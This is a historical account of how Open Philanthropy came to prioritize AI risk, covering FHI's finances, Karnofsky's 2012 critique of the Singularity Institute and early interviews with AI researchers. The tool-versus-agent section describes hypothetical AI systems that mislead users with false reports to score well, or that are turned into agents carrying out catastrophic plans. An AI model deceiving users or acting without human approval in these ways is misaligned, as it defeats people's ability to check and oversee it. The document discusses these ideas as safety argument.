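# Open Philanthropy, the Future of Humanity Institute and the decision to prioritize AI risk

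## The institute and the funder

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research centre at the University of Oxford that studied humanity's long-term prospects from 2005 until it closed in April 2024. Open Philanthropy, which took the name Coefficient Giving in 2025, is an American grantmaker whose money comes mostly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. In 2012 its leaders publicly doubted that AI risk was a good cause for donors. By 2016 they had made it a major priority, and Open Philanthropy later became FHI's most important funder.

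FHI mainly studied existential risks, meaning those that would destroy Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. "AI risk" is short for Open Philanthropy's term "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence", which covers accidents with powerful systems, deliberate misuse and harmful effects on society.

### The Future of Humanity Institute

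The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI with money from the philanthropist James Martin and directed it throughout. According to Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Bostrom heard from a fellow philosopher, Julian Savulescu, that Martin planned to fund future-oriented research at Oxford, and made his case to the university's development office. Institute lore also places Bostrom next to Martin at a donors' dinner, though nobody seems to remember the details well. In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest donation in its history, and a small part of it funded FHI. The institute received the money through the James Martin 21st Century School, later the Oxford Martin School, initially for only three years.

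AI was a minor part of the Future of Humanity Institute's (FHI) work at first. Its first web page announced four research programmes: two on improving human capacities and the ethics of doing so, one on global catastrophes, and one on future technologies, which included artificial intelligence and molecular manufacturing as examples. Anders Sandberg, who worked at FHI from its early years, wrote its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). He dates the turn to AI from 2009, when Bostrom began a book on existential risk whose chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence* (2014). FHI hired its first technical researchers on AI safety in 2011 and 2012.

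In its first years FHI had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and they took on work that mattered less to them because it was funded. Sandberg quotes a comment from the time that the institute's output was scattered because it had too little unrestricted money from private donors and had to "chase academic funding pots". Its first large project was an EU project on human enhancement, which the staff used partly as cover for working on the questions they cared about.

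*A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014* (Beckstead, 2014), an interview with FHI's senior academic manager, gives the best picture of the institute's finances before Open Philanthropy funded it. The interview puts the previous year's budget at about £700,000, which paid for nine researchers, two project managers and one administrator. Reserves and general-purpose funds came to about £100,000. More than 80% of the income came from "industry and academic funders" through two large projects, one due to end in August 2015 and the other in April 2016. FHI had no guaranteed grant income after that.

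Open Philanthropy (2017) also wrote that academic grants made up most of FHI's funding, which was by then about £1 million a year. But Sandberg attributes 60% of the money from 2005 to 2016 to the Martin School, 20% to the reinsurance company Amlin, which paid FHI to study systemic risk in insurance, and 20% to private donors. On those figures, much of the "academic" money was a philanthropist's gift that had passed through the university. The split can only be rough, since it omits the EU project and the $1.8 million that FHI researchers won in 2015 from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk.

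It is also unclear when the School stopped funding FHI. The Oxford Martin School's *The Future of Humanity Institute* dates the end of direct funding to 2012, while its *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) dates it to 2015. The two dates probably refer to different grants. Sandberg records a founding grant that, with extensions, came to £1.3 million from 2006 to 2012, followed by £1.2 million for a programme on the impacts of future technology. Bostrom also directed that programme, which shared FHI's rooms.

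The institute most lacked unrestricted funding. Ó hÉigeartaigh told Beckstead that Bostrom and Daniel Dewey, whose fellowship was paid for by a private donor, could work almost entirely on what they thought most important. The other researchers worked under "fairly substantial constraints" from institutional funders. FHI had recently run down its reserves to keep two people employed between grants. About eighteen months earlier, it had advertised a post and found four applicants it wanted, but could afford only one.

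Ó hÉigeartaigh also described what FHI would do with larger sums. With around £60,000, it would build up reserves, offer thesis prizes and fly in journalists. Ten times that would pay for administrators, secure Bostrom's salary after August 2015 and free researchers from restrictive grants. With £3 million, FHI could run a joint programme with its sister centre at Cambridge. He thought that if FHI suddenly received £2 million, good people would be harder to find than money, but that a more systematic search would find them.

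The interviewer, Nick Beckstead, was a research fellow at FHI at the time, and he warned readers that he might favour easy questions. In the list he sent beforehand, he named himself as someone FHI had probably wanted to hire a year earlier but could not afford. He later worked for Open Philanthropy and handled its grants to the institute.

### From GiveWell to Coefficient Giving

Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld launched in 2007 to find charities backed by strong evidence. Karnofsky led Open Philanthropy while it changed its position on AI, wrote much of its public reasoning, and left in April 2024.

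By 2011 Karnofsky found GiveWell's method confining. It ruled out whole fields in advance, and it favoured charities that could use almost any amount of money, because GiveWell could not know how much its readers would give. *Announcing GiveWell Labs* (Karnofsky, 2011) set out an alternative that would consider any giving opportunity in any sector. GiveWell Labs was to take about a quarter of the organisation's research time, and donors had pledged at least $1 million to it.

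In the same year, Karnofsky and Hassenfeld met Tuna and Moskovitz, whose wealth soon made the pledge look small. Tuna and Moskovitz planned to give most of it away within their lifetimes through a new foundation, Good Ventures. Tuna joined GiveWell's board and spent a year talking to other philanthropists before deciding that GiveWell suited her best. In *GiveWell and Good Ventures*, Karnofsky (2012) announced that the two organisations would "act as a single team" wherever their interests overlapped, with one list of priorities and one channel for requests, though each kept full authority over its own money. He called the arrangement unusual and acknowledged that it might be a bad idea.

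In August 2014 GiveWell Labs became the Open Philanthropy Project. Karnofsky explained in *Open Philanthropy Project (formerly GiveWell Labs)* (2014) that "open" meant both open to many causes and open about the work. The name was then only a brand with a website, and the staff still belonged to either GiveWell or Good Ventures.

The Open Philanthropy Project became legally independent on 1 June 2017. Karnofsky (2017), in *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization*, said one reason was that the Project did much more debatable work than GiveWell and could damage GiveWell's reputation for caution. It was set up as a limited liability company, which left it freer to recommend investments and political contributions as well as grants to charities. Tuna and Moskovitz sat on its five-member board with Karnofsky, Hassenfeld and Alexander Berger, so the main donors helped to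 oversee the organisation that advised them. GiveWell (2017) gives the same date and also says the Project began as a partnership. The Oxford Martin School's 2018 announcement says Good Ventures operated the Project until 2017, which is inconsistent with both accounts.

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that it had by then helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion and wanted to advise other donors too. Before it began raising money from others, it had worked mainly as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures", according to *The Story Behind Our New Name* (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

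Good Ventures has no full-time staff. In 2023 it paid for $575 million in grants that Open Philanthropy recommended, and around $4 million in other areas that interested the foundation. Its money therefore went to AI risk mostly because of what Open Philanthropy's staff came to believe, though the donors sat on Open Philanthropy's board.

### How the funder chooses causes

Open Philanthropy picked its causes first and looked for grants within them afterwards. It judged a cause on three criteria, which it treats as stand-ins for how much good a dollar will do:

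- importance, meaning how many individuals the problem affects and how deeply;
- neglectedness, meaning how little philanthropic money the problem already attracts (early documents call this "crowdedness", the same measure turned round);
- tractability, meaning how much further progress philanthropic money can buy.

Lead poisoning illustrates these criteria. Coefficient Giving attributes around a million deaths a year to it, about as many as to malaria or tuberculosis. Before the organisation set up a dedicated fund, philanthropists spent only $10 million to $15 million a year on the problem, less than 1% of what malaria or tuberculosis received. There was also evidence that money could help. After Bangladesh's food safety authority acted against lead in turmeric, a follow-up study found that blood lead levels had fallen by roughly 30%.

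Nobody can measure a reduction in the probability of catastrophe in the same way. Coefficient Giving concedes that formal cost-effectiveness estimates are less illuminating for such goals, and instead uses intermediate aims, rankings and qualitative comparison. The criteria still apply to AI risk, but the values that go into them are judgements, so the cause's ranking can change when those judgements do, without any new measurement.

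The work begins with a shallow investigation, a brief study that helps the staff decide whether to look further. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, for example, covers what the problem is, what a donor could do about it and who else is working on it. Causes that look promising get a deeper study, and the best of them become focus areas with their own staff.

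In choosing causes, Karnofsky said, the project placed "an emphasis on upside" and was somewhat comfortable with debatable calls. Open Philanthropy calls this attitude hits-based giving, which means accepting that most grants may fail in order to find a few with very large effects. If a funder makes ten equal grants, and nine achieve nothing while the tenth does fifty times as much good as a safe grant of the same size, the ten together do five times as much good as ten safe grants. The reasoning holds only if the funder can recognise likely hits in advance. Outsiders have trouble checking this, because they should expect to see a string of failures whether or not the funder has that ability.

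### How a grant is made

Most grants started with a conversation, since Open Philanthropy did not use a standard application form. A staff member, called the grant investigator, studied the proposal, usually over one to three months, and wrote up the case for it. Senior staff discussed the case and decided whether to approve the grant. Open Philanthropy then sent a formal recommendation to an outside funding partner, such as the Good Ventures foundation or the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which made its own legal checks and paid the grant. The partner had the legal right to refuse but almost never did. Of more than 3,500 recommended grants, over 99.5% went ahead, and most of the exceptions fell through at the grantee's request. After payment, the investigator checked progress, often every six months.

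The system deliberately gives the investigator a lot of power. Toner explained in *Our Grantmaking So Far* that the funder wanted as few decision-makers as possible, so that it could make risky, long-term grants without easily verifiable evidence. According to a March 2017 update, senior staff had to understand and agree with the case for at least half of a programme officer's grantmaking. For up to 40%, it was enough that they could easily imagine agreeing if they knew more. Up to 10% could go ahead at the officer's discretion after some basic checks.

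Open Philanthropy also published its reasons for many grants online, including its doubts, although by 2017 it no longer did so in detail for every grant. It wrote these texts itself, whereas most foundations ask applicants to write the case for a grant. The page for its 2017 grant to FHI is typical, and covers the budget, the case for the grant, the reservations and the questions to ask later. Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages* describes how the communications team drafts the text after the grant is approved, the investigator signs it off, and the grantee may see it before publication. FHI's staff reviewed the page for their grant. These pages are good evidence of what the funder was willing to say publicly about a grantee, but weaker evidence of everything its staff thought.

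### People on both sides

Beckstead investigated that 2017 grant. He had moved from FHI to Open Philanthropy in 2014. In October of that year, Karnofsky (2014) wrote in *Update on Open Philanthropy Project* that Beckstead, still at FHI, was studying possible catastrophic risks for the funder on contract and would join full time in December.

Carl Shulman, a research associate at FHI who worked on AI risk, had contact with the funder even earlier. GiveWell's *A Conversation with Carl Shulman on September 25, 2013* (2013) records his discussion with two GiveWell analysts about how likely global catastrophes are and how much future generations matter morally.

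FHI's people were talking to the funder, and in Beckstead's case working for it, before it had settled on AI risk. That makes influence plausible but doesn't prove it, because the funder's staff were also reading and consulting well beyond Oxford. The two questions for this history are what led the funder to prioritize AI risk between 2012 and 2016, and how its money then affected the institute.

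## Why Karnofsky turned down the case for AI risk, 2007–2012

Karnofsky first heard the case for AI risk in 2007, the year GiveWell started, from people around the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. This small American non-profit later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Eliezer Yudkowsky, its leading thinker, argued that a machine far more intelligent than people would probably not share human goals unless its makers had solved the value alignment problem of how to give it the right objectives.

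Nine years later Karnofsky described his reaction in a long personal document, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. Shulman was one of the people he met early on. Members of the circle pointed him to Bostrom's argument that the best way to do good was to reduce existential risk, so it reached him through acquaintances in the United States rather than the institute in Oxford.

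### Bostrom's case for reducing existential risk

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) argued that an advanced civilisation could sustain people with the energy that stars now pour into empty space, so each second that humanity delays spreading to other stars loses potential lives. To estimate how many, he assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, holds about 10¹³ stars. A computer powered by one star might perform 10⁴² operations per second. Simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷, so each star could run 10²⁵ minds at a time and the whole supercluster 10³⁸. If each mind lives for a century, a century of delay loses 10³⁸ lives, or around 10²⁹ per second. Even without simulated people, ten billion biological humans around an average star would mean a loss of more than 10¹³ lives per second.

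Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian, who wants the largest possible total of well-being, should put reducing existential risk ahead of speeding up technology, even though these numbers seem to favor speed. He summarized the utilitarian's duty in the maxim "Minimize existential risk!" Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas people today could bring settlement forward by years or decades at most. If the stars stay usable for a billion years, a delay of ten million years loses one hundredth of the total, the same expected loss as one extra percentage point of risk that humanity never reaches them. Even a small reduction in that risk therefore outweighs any realistic gain in speed.

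The conclusion does not require strict utilitarianism. Bostrom thought it would hold on any view that adds up the good in different lives and does not count future lives for less, and that it could still hold if both conditions were weakened somewhat. The case is weaker if morality concerns only people who already exist or will exist anyway. On that view, extinction would take about forty years of life from each of the six billion people then alive, a terrible loss but one comparable to world poverty or disease. Bostrom replied that some of those people might live long enough to enjoy the wealth of other stars. Even a 1% chance of that could mean they had an astronomical amount to gain, though they would then have reason to want speed as well as safety.

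Bostrom wrote the essay two years before FHI existed. He does not identify the most likely existential risk or show that donations could reduce it, so a donor could not act on the essay alone. To justify giving to the Singularity Institute, a donor also had to believe that AI was a serious threat and that this group could do something about it.

### What Karnofsky made of it

Karnofsky agreed with the institute's supporters that very powerful AI was possible in principle, that it might be among the most important developments in history, and that nothing guaranteed it would be friendly. GiveWell (2010) published a short statement of his position before that year's Singularity Summit, the institute's conference. He saw "enormous risks and upsides" in AI and thought it a shame that many people laughed the subject off, but he did not consider the institute a strong opportunity for donors. Beckstead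 was already among the commenters.

Karnofsky felt unqualified to judge the institute's ideas, so he looked at who endorsed them. Hardly anyone with expertise that seemed relevant did, and a wide range of people he spoke to found the ideas silly. He took this as a sign that strong counterarguments existed, though he could not say what they were.

He also distrusted the style of reasoning, because he believed that any one person's reasoning is very unreliable and that people mostly arrive at good ideas by trying something, seeing how it goes and adjusting. *Astronomical Waste*, his example of the opposite approach, used about five pages of simple logic to reach a conclusion that would reorder all of ethics. When he tried such arguments on friends, they thought the arguments were crazy but could not easily say why. Karnofsky did not know whether any threat of human extinction was realistic,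 or whether governments were already handling the useful countermeasures.

Karnofsky's acquaintances in the circle suspected that he was rejecting their ideas because they sounded absurd. He had considered that, but he also worried about being biased in their favor. He enjoyed their blogs and the way they expressed beliefs using Bayes's rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. He feared that he and they both gave too much weight to arguments phrased in a way they liked, and he resolved to become more like people with visible achievements.

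All of this comes from the Open Philanthropy retrospective, which Karnofsky wrote after changing his mind, so he may have made his earlier reasoning neater than it was. But it is consistent with what he published at the time.

### Discounting shaky estimates

Some of the institute's supporters told Karnofsky that its goal was so important that even an infinitesimal chance of success would make it the best charity. This argument resembles a puzzle called Pascal's mugging, a name that originated at the institute. In the puzzle, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to harm an unimaginably large number of people if he does not get it. The threat is almost certainly empty. But if the victim multiplies the harm by its probability, and that probability is fixed above zero, the mugger can name a number large enough to make paying the better bet.

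Karnofsky's answer, GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), illustrates its basic point with restaurant reviews. Most people would trust a restaurant that averages 4.75 stars over 200 reviews more than one that averages five stars over three. The website BeerAdvocate applied this intuition to its rankings by adding the equivalent of ten reviews at the site's average score, 3.66, to every beer. A beer with three real five-star reviews then scores about 3.97, and one with a hundred scores about 4.88.

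Charity estimates do not come with a number of reviews, so Karnofsky needed a more general formula. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, derived it for him. It starts from a prior, meaning what a donor would expect of an action before seeing the estimate, with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*. The donor then sees an estimate *x*, whose error has standard deviation *e*. If the prior and the error both follow normal, bell-shaped distributions, the best guess is an average of *m* and *x*, each weighted by the inverse of its variance:

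best guess = (*m*/*s*² + *x*/*e*²) ÷ (1/*s*² + 1/*e*²)

Karnofsky's illustrations use a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and an estimate of 10. The formula then simplifies to 10 ÷ (1 + *e*²), so the result depends only on the error, *e*.

| Standard deviation of the error | Weight on the estimate | Best guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% | 8 |
| 1 | 50% | 5 |
| 3 | 10% | 1 |
| 10 | about 1% | about 0.1 |

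The estimate in every row is unbiased, meaning it is as likely to be too low as too high. But when the error is 10, the donor should almost ignore it.

To apply the formula to the mugger, Karnofsky assumed that the error is as large as the claim. For a claim of size *X*, the best guess is then *X* ÷ (*X*² + 1), or just under 1/*X*, so a more extravagant threat deserves less attention. He contrasted this with the habit of discounting a shaky estimate by a percentage that sounds cautious. For a claim of one million, a 99.99% discount still leaves 100, while the formula gives about one millionth.

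The arithmetic is right, but it depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that the error grows quickly with the size of the claim. If it grew only as the square root of *X*, the best guess would level off near 1 instead of shrinking towards zero. The second is that the prior has thin tails. A normal distribution gives a value ten standard deviations above the mean a probability below one in 10²³, so anyone who adopts it has more or less ruled out enormous effects before looking at any evidence. If a few actions matter millions of times more than typical ones, a normal distribution is the wrong prior, and the proper discount on a large claim may be much smaller.

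Toby Ord, a philosopher, replied in the comments on behalf of the charity-promoting group Giving What We Can. He agreed that donors should pull estimates towards a prior, just as they should expect someone who scores 150 on one IQ test to score lower on the next. But he did not think a normal or log-normal prior was right for the mugging case. He also thought Karnofsky had conflated the goal of maximising expected value, which few would dispute, with bad ways of calculating it. Amodei took a middle position. He wrote that expected value might be the correct goal, but that people who write down explicit probabilities and payoffs usually mislead themselves and do better with intuition and rules of thumb.

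Another commenter, David Barry, showed that the prior matters a lot even for ordinary health charities. He assumed that an estimate of $100 per life saved lay at the edge of the best 5%. A typical charity then saves a life for about $4,500 if the middle 95% of charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, but for about $260 if they differ only by a factor of ten.

Karnofsky could not state his own prior for charities. He thought his gut feeling drew on far more information than he could write down, though he admitted that trusting it could be an excuse for believing what he liked. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) later criticised attempts to handle this kind of uncertainty with Bayesian formulas. It accepts that people who pick the most promising of many rough estimates tend to be disappointed, even if each estimate is unbiased, but rejects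 the idea that precise probabilities can capture all uncertainty.

A more basic limitation of the argument for AI risk was that it answered only people who relied on tiny probabilities, which the institute's leading figures did not. Karnofsky had long thought Pascal's mugging was his main disagreement with the supporters, but by 2012 he acknowledged in print that the institute's representatives also rejected reasoning from tiny probabilities. The formula can still be used to discount a guess about what a donation would achieve, even if the person making it puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more. To dispute anything beyond that guess, Karnofsky had to argue about AI itself.

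### Tools and agents

He began to do so in 2011, while planning GiveWell Labs and answering more questions from readers about donating to the institute. In May he and Amodei spoke by phone with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported the institute. Karnofsky doubted that anyone could do useful safety research so early, and compared it to designing Facebook before people used the internet (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). Tallinn replied that he put the probability of humanity dying in an AI disaster in double digits. He likened this to having a terminal disease, and thought even a badly timed search for a cure was better than doing nothing.

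In the emails that followed, Karnofsky proposed a system that would only make predictions and report them, much as Google Maps suggests a route and leaves the driving to the user. Tallinn had not considered this. A day later he answered that such a system would be unstable, because someone could connect it to a trivial program that queries it for how to reach a goal and then carries out the answers. The program might, for example, repeatedly query it for what data to send over the internet to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere.

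Karnofsky agreed that the predictor would be "enormously dangerous", because it would help its user get whatever that user wanted. But he was more worried about a person using it to take over the world, and he did not expect research on friendly AI to reduce that risk much.

On 11 May 2012, Karnofsky published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a full critique explaining why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute (Karnofsky 2012). He posted it only on Less Wrong, a discussion site popular with the institute's supporters.

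Karnofsky first imagined that the institute had built a vastly intelligent machine, and that a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked an argument that the machine was friendly. He still put the chance of catastrophe above 90%. A single error in the argument, the chosen values or the machine's model of the world might be fatal, and nobody would have tested the theory by experiment. This was a reason to doubt the institute's plan, but it gave little reason to worry less about AI.

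Karnofsky's alternative rested on a distinction between tools and agents. Both start by calculating which action would best achieve some goal, given a fixed set of data. An agent then performs that action, while a tool displays it with its likely consequences and the alternatives, and people decide what to do. Karnofsky thought it was a mistake to speak of a tool as wanting anything, so he saw no reason to expect one to deceive people deliberately. *Tools versus agents*, a reply on Less Wrong, gives the example of a system that is asked to prevent human suffering and might find two plans, one to kill everybody and one to cure all diseases. With a tool, people would see both plans before either was carried out.

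Karnofsky argued that practically all existing software could run as a tool, so people should expect the same of general AI. He thought a powerful tool could also help its users work out how to build a safe agent. He feared that the Singularity Institute was increasing the danger by encouraging researchers to think about agents. The institute had published almost nothing to explain why tools would not work.

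Karnofsky anticipated the reply that people racing for power would build agents anyway. He answered that anyone so reckless would also ignore the Singularity Institute's theory of friendliness, because using it would slow them down, and he thought security measures would be a better defence. Less Wrong users then discussed his objections in separate threads. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection* took up the third, that the institute's scenario was far more specific than it first appeared.

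### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky (2012) argued in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* that a tool AI is less simple than its description in English suggests. A planner cannot examine every possible action on a hard problem, so it has to use shortcuts in its search, and its answer depends on those shortcuts as well as on the goal its users gave it. Shulman and Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, contributed to the reply.

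Explaining the answer is difficult too. The chess computer Deep Blue can recommend a pawn move, but the full reason is a tree of billions of possible continuations. A more powerful system might recommend a DNA sequence that makes a cancer-curing protein, and people would have no way to check it.

Designers might respond by scoring the tool on how accurately users understand its predictions. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a Less Wrong commenter to show how that could fail. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the tool reports that death is certain and close. The patient despairs and dies by suicide, and the disease is gone at no cost. Scoring the tool on good outcomes instead could lead it to give false reports whenever they would produce outcomes that score well. Either way, the designers face much the same problem as the designers of an agent and need much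 the same skills. Yudkowsky compared Karnofsky's view to thinking that an expert in optimising orange sales could not do the same for bananas.

He also disputed that software normally waits for human approval. Computers reallocate memory, cars apply stability control, factory robots move, and trading programs place orders within microseconds, all without it. He suggested that people overestimate how many programs require approval because those are the ones they notice.

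Yudkowsky made a strong case that tools need careful design. His case that they are no safer than agents was weaker, and he did not quite claim that they were. In the comments on Karnofsky's post, he rejected the slogan that a sufficiently advanced tool is indistinguishable from an agent, and allowed that tools might have some advantage in safety. A systems administrator commented there that, in their experience, once a program answers questions reliably, its owner lets it act with as little human input as possible. This is a serious problem for Karnofsky's proposal, because a user who wants to save time could turn even a well-designed tool into an agent.

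The argument continued long after 2012. Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, traced the idea of tool AI to the exchange with Tallinn and warned that people could misuse even a safe tool, which Karnofsky had conceded at the start. On the other side, Drexler (2019), in the FHI technical report *Reframing Superintelligence*, complained that studies of superintelligence had typically assumed a rational agent pursuing a goal, a model theorists first developed as an idealised picture of human decision makers.

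### Doubts about the organisation

Karnofsky's other complaint was about the institute itself. It had only four full-time employees, on salaries of about $36,000 to $80,000, according to interview notes from GiveWell (2011). Yet its staff seemed to think they might build general AI themselves, well ahead of everyone else. Karnofsky saw few technical credentials or achievements to support this ambition. He had suggested that the staff prove their insights by producing something marketable, such as translation software. Tallinn, who vouched for the staff's intelligence, thought this was like demanding that a cure for a deadly disease also be useful for something else.

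The institute largely conceded the criticism of its management. Muehlhauser read a draft of the critique and agreed with the complaints about past competence. He listed recent improvements in a comment under Karnofsky's post, including consolidated bank accounts that three or four people now checked regularly. When he took over as director and phoned the institute's advisers, most of them told him nobody there had ever asked for their advice. Yudkowsky wrote that he had known he lacked the ability to run the organisation.

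The admissions impressed some readers, but one inferred that an institute that had neglected basic, well-understood advice on running a non-profit might also have neglected the basics in its disagreements with mainstream AI researchers. Karnofsky reasoned similarly, treating practical competence as evidence about judgement on questions he could not check directly. That evidence is weak, since people can manage money badly and still be right about AI, but he had little other evidence to use.

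Karnofsky concluded that withholding money would probably help the institute's mission more than giving it. But in the same post, he called existential risk reduction a fairly promising area for philanthropy and said he planned to investigate it further.

### The guess about the experts

In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that his most important question had been why so few people with relevant-seeming expertise were worried about value alignment. He assumed that the more important a topic is, the more likely a community of recognised experts is to study it. He therefore thought that if those experts ignored the institute, they probably had strong counterarguments and saw no point in engaging. By 2012 his best guess was that these counterarguments concerned the distinction between tools and agents. Friends in technical fields often found the idea of a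 tool intuitive, and no supporter of the institute had given him a good reason to expect agents.

This was a guess about what AI researchers thought, so Karnofsky could test it. If he was right, researchers who took up the subject would raise strong objections, and at least some would make a point similar to his about tools. If they had never thought about the subject, the institute's arguments would be new to them.

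Some evidence against the guess was already available. Tallinn had told Karnofsky in 2011 that AI developers were not necessarily aware of the problem, and had quoted Moshe Looks, who led work on general AI at Google, urging developers at an Oxford conference to listen to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky added that none of a series of researchers and writers he named, all of whom had thought about advanced AI, had treated tools as the obvious solution. Some had proposed different ones, such as merging humans with machines. The leading AI textbook discussed AI risk and friendly AI for three and a half pages without presenting tools as the answer. If the distinction explained why most experts kept quiet, it is odd that those who did write about the subject did not emphasize it more.

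None of this evidence was conclusive. Tallinn was a committed supporter reporting his own conversations, and Yudkowsky chose the names on his list. Karnofsky had talked mainly to friends and to people around the institute, so his evidence was no better. He began to meet more professional AI researchers only after moving to San Francisco in 2013. Over the next two years he gave up his guess, largely because of how those researchers received Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

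## The search among global catastrophic risks, 2013–2014

Karnofsky had ended his 2012 critique by saying that he planned to look further into existential risk, and he was able to do so through GiveWell Labs. Its staff used a broader category than Bostrom's, global catastrophic risks, which they defined as risks bad enough to change humanity's very long-term course for the worse. These could include a drastic slowdown in the growth of living standards, as well as the end of industrial civilisation or human extinction.

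### The first list

Karnofsky came to these risks through an argument about economic growth. He thought that growth and technology were likely to do a great deal of good in ways nobody could foresee. The objection that worried him most was that they might also cause a worldwide disaster. On 23 May 2013, Karnofsky (2013), in *Possible Global Catastrophic Risks*, listed seven possibilities:

- more powerful technology that makes wars, terrorism and accidents more dangerous
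- a natural pandemic
- climate change
- a failure to keep innovating
- a shortage of some resource, such as oil or water
- an asteroid, supervolcano or solar flare
- an oppressive government that gains power over much of the world

AI appeared only in the first item, next to nuclear and biological weapons. Karnofsky thought the odds of complete human extinction from any of the seven within about a century were "quite low". He reasoned that killing everybody would take weapons far more destructive than any in existence. Superpowers were unlikely to use them, rogue states had rarely obtained the most powerful weapons, and some people would survive in remote places or government refuges. These are reasons to doubt that people would deliberately exterminate each other, but they hardly apply to the scenario he had argued about with the Singularity Institute a year earlier, in which the AI system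 itself does the damage.

By March 2014 the staff had completed 19 shallow investigations and two of medium depth, most of them on catastrophic risks or American policy. Karnofsky (2014) explained in *GiveWell Labs* that the staff had picked topics partly because they were easy to study quickly, as the staff were still "learning how to learn". Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute, disliked the selection. In a conversation that January, Karnofsky pointed out that half of the shallow investigations concerned global catastrophic risks, and Muehlhauser replied that they were the ones "that knowably don't matter" for most of the value at stake. Open Philanthropy (2014) published the transcript.

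GiveWell Labs now aimed to commit to causes in both categories by the end of 2014, which Karnofsky called a stretch goal that they might well miss. A commitment would probably mean at least one staff member working on the cause for several years, with $5 million to $30 million a year to give away. The staff expected to manage only one to three causes in each category, so AI faced strong competition. Being chosen would matter a lot to the small organisations working on AI, since even $5 million was more than four times what FHI spent in a year.

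### Three AI researchers

GiveWell began its shallow investigation of AI in January 2014. The staff already knew the main arguments from years of informal discussions with MIRI, so, according to Open Philanthropy, they started by trying to find out why mainstream computer scientists had engaged with those arguments so little. Karnofsky had guessed in 2012 that the scientists had strong counterarguments. He recalled in Open Philanthropy's retrospective that, since moving to San Francisco, he had begun to suspect that many of them were simply uninterested or afraid of looking unserious.

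Alexander Berger, a senior research analyst at GiveWell, interviewed three professors. Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student at Stanford who advised the funder, joined him for the first two interviews. GiveWell published summaries of the conversations rather than transcripts.

Tom Mitchell chaired the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Mitchell on February 19, 2014* (2014), he doubted that advanced AI would be a significant concern for the next 20 to 40 years. He worried more about computer viruses and about how poorly society handles the trade-off between privacy and useful data. In his view, criminals gain from writing viruses, whereas researchers have few incentives to build an AI that threatens everyone. He could imagine an accident in the very long run if researchers let a language-learning system like his own send emails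 or host web pages, and a more sophisticated version became too hard to understand. He thought the question deserved "at least a little bit" of thought.

Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the leading AI textbook, was much more concerned. He told GiveWell that the risks needed attention now, because progress had sped up and a company could earn billions from a marginal improvement in its algorithms. GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014) also records why he thought his colleagues were silent about the risks. He said they associated the subject with science fiction and with people who lacked technical credentials, and some took it as an attack on their field. Most were busy with more immediate problems, and no one had a technical framework for studying the risks rigorously. Russell suggested a retreat of a week or two for about a dozen researchers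 to create one. He expected useful results a few years later, after which government science agencies might take over the funding.

Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University saw no evidence that machines were likely to improve themselves in an accelerating chain reaction, though he did not rule it out. He saw memory as one obstacle, because CALO, a digital assistant he had worked on for the American military's research agency, could run for only about a week before it filled its disks. He also doubted that there was a strong economic reason to build a machine with general human abilities. In the nearer term, he worried about crime, such as malware that imitates a bank's customers or bots that spread false rumours to move share prices. He would still have welcomed a foundation that paid for meetings on AI safety, and he thought that research grants would attract academics to the subject, according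 to GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* (2014).

Karnofsky's guess had some basis, since Mitchell and Dietterich had counterarguments. But their arguments were about timing, incentives and memory, and both men still wanted more discussion of the subject. Russell's explanation counted against the guess, because a fear of looking foolish is not evidence of how large the risk is.

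Two of the three professors made points close to Karnofsky's distinction between tools and agents. Russell thought that a system that could only check whether propositions were valid would be less risky than one that made decisions, because most of the danger would depend on what people did with its answers. Dietterich saw less benefit in giving machines autonomy over decisions that people can make slowly. Karnofsky had expected experts to use the distinction to explain why the field ignored the risks. Neither of them did, though three professors are a very small sample.

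### Berger's ranking

In *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas*, published on 26 June 2014, Berger (2014) set out which of these risks he would choose. He first assessed the category as a whole on importance, crowdedness and tractability. Natural catastrophes are so rare that their expected toll may be only hundreds or thousands of deaths a year, so the case for the category's importance rests on new technology and the value of future generations. The category did better on crowdedness, since insurers and governments pay these risks little attention, partly because people who do not yet exist cannot hold them to account. It did worst on tractability, because humanity has little practice with such threats and may need to get its response right the first time, and because a donor would struggle to know whether a grant had helped. Berger tentatively concluded that the category's importance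 and lack of crowding outweighed its poor tractability.

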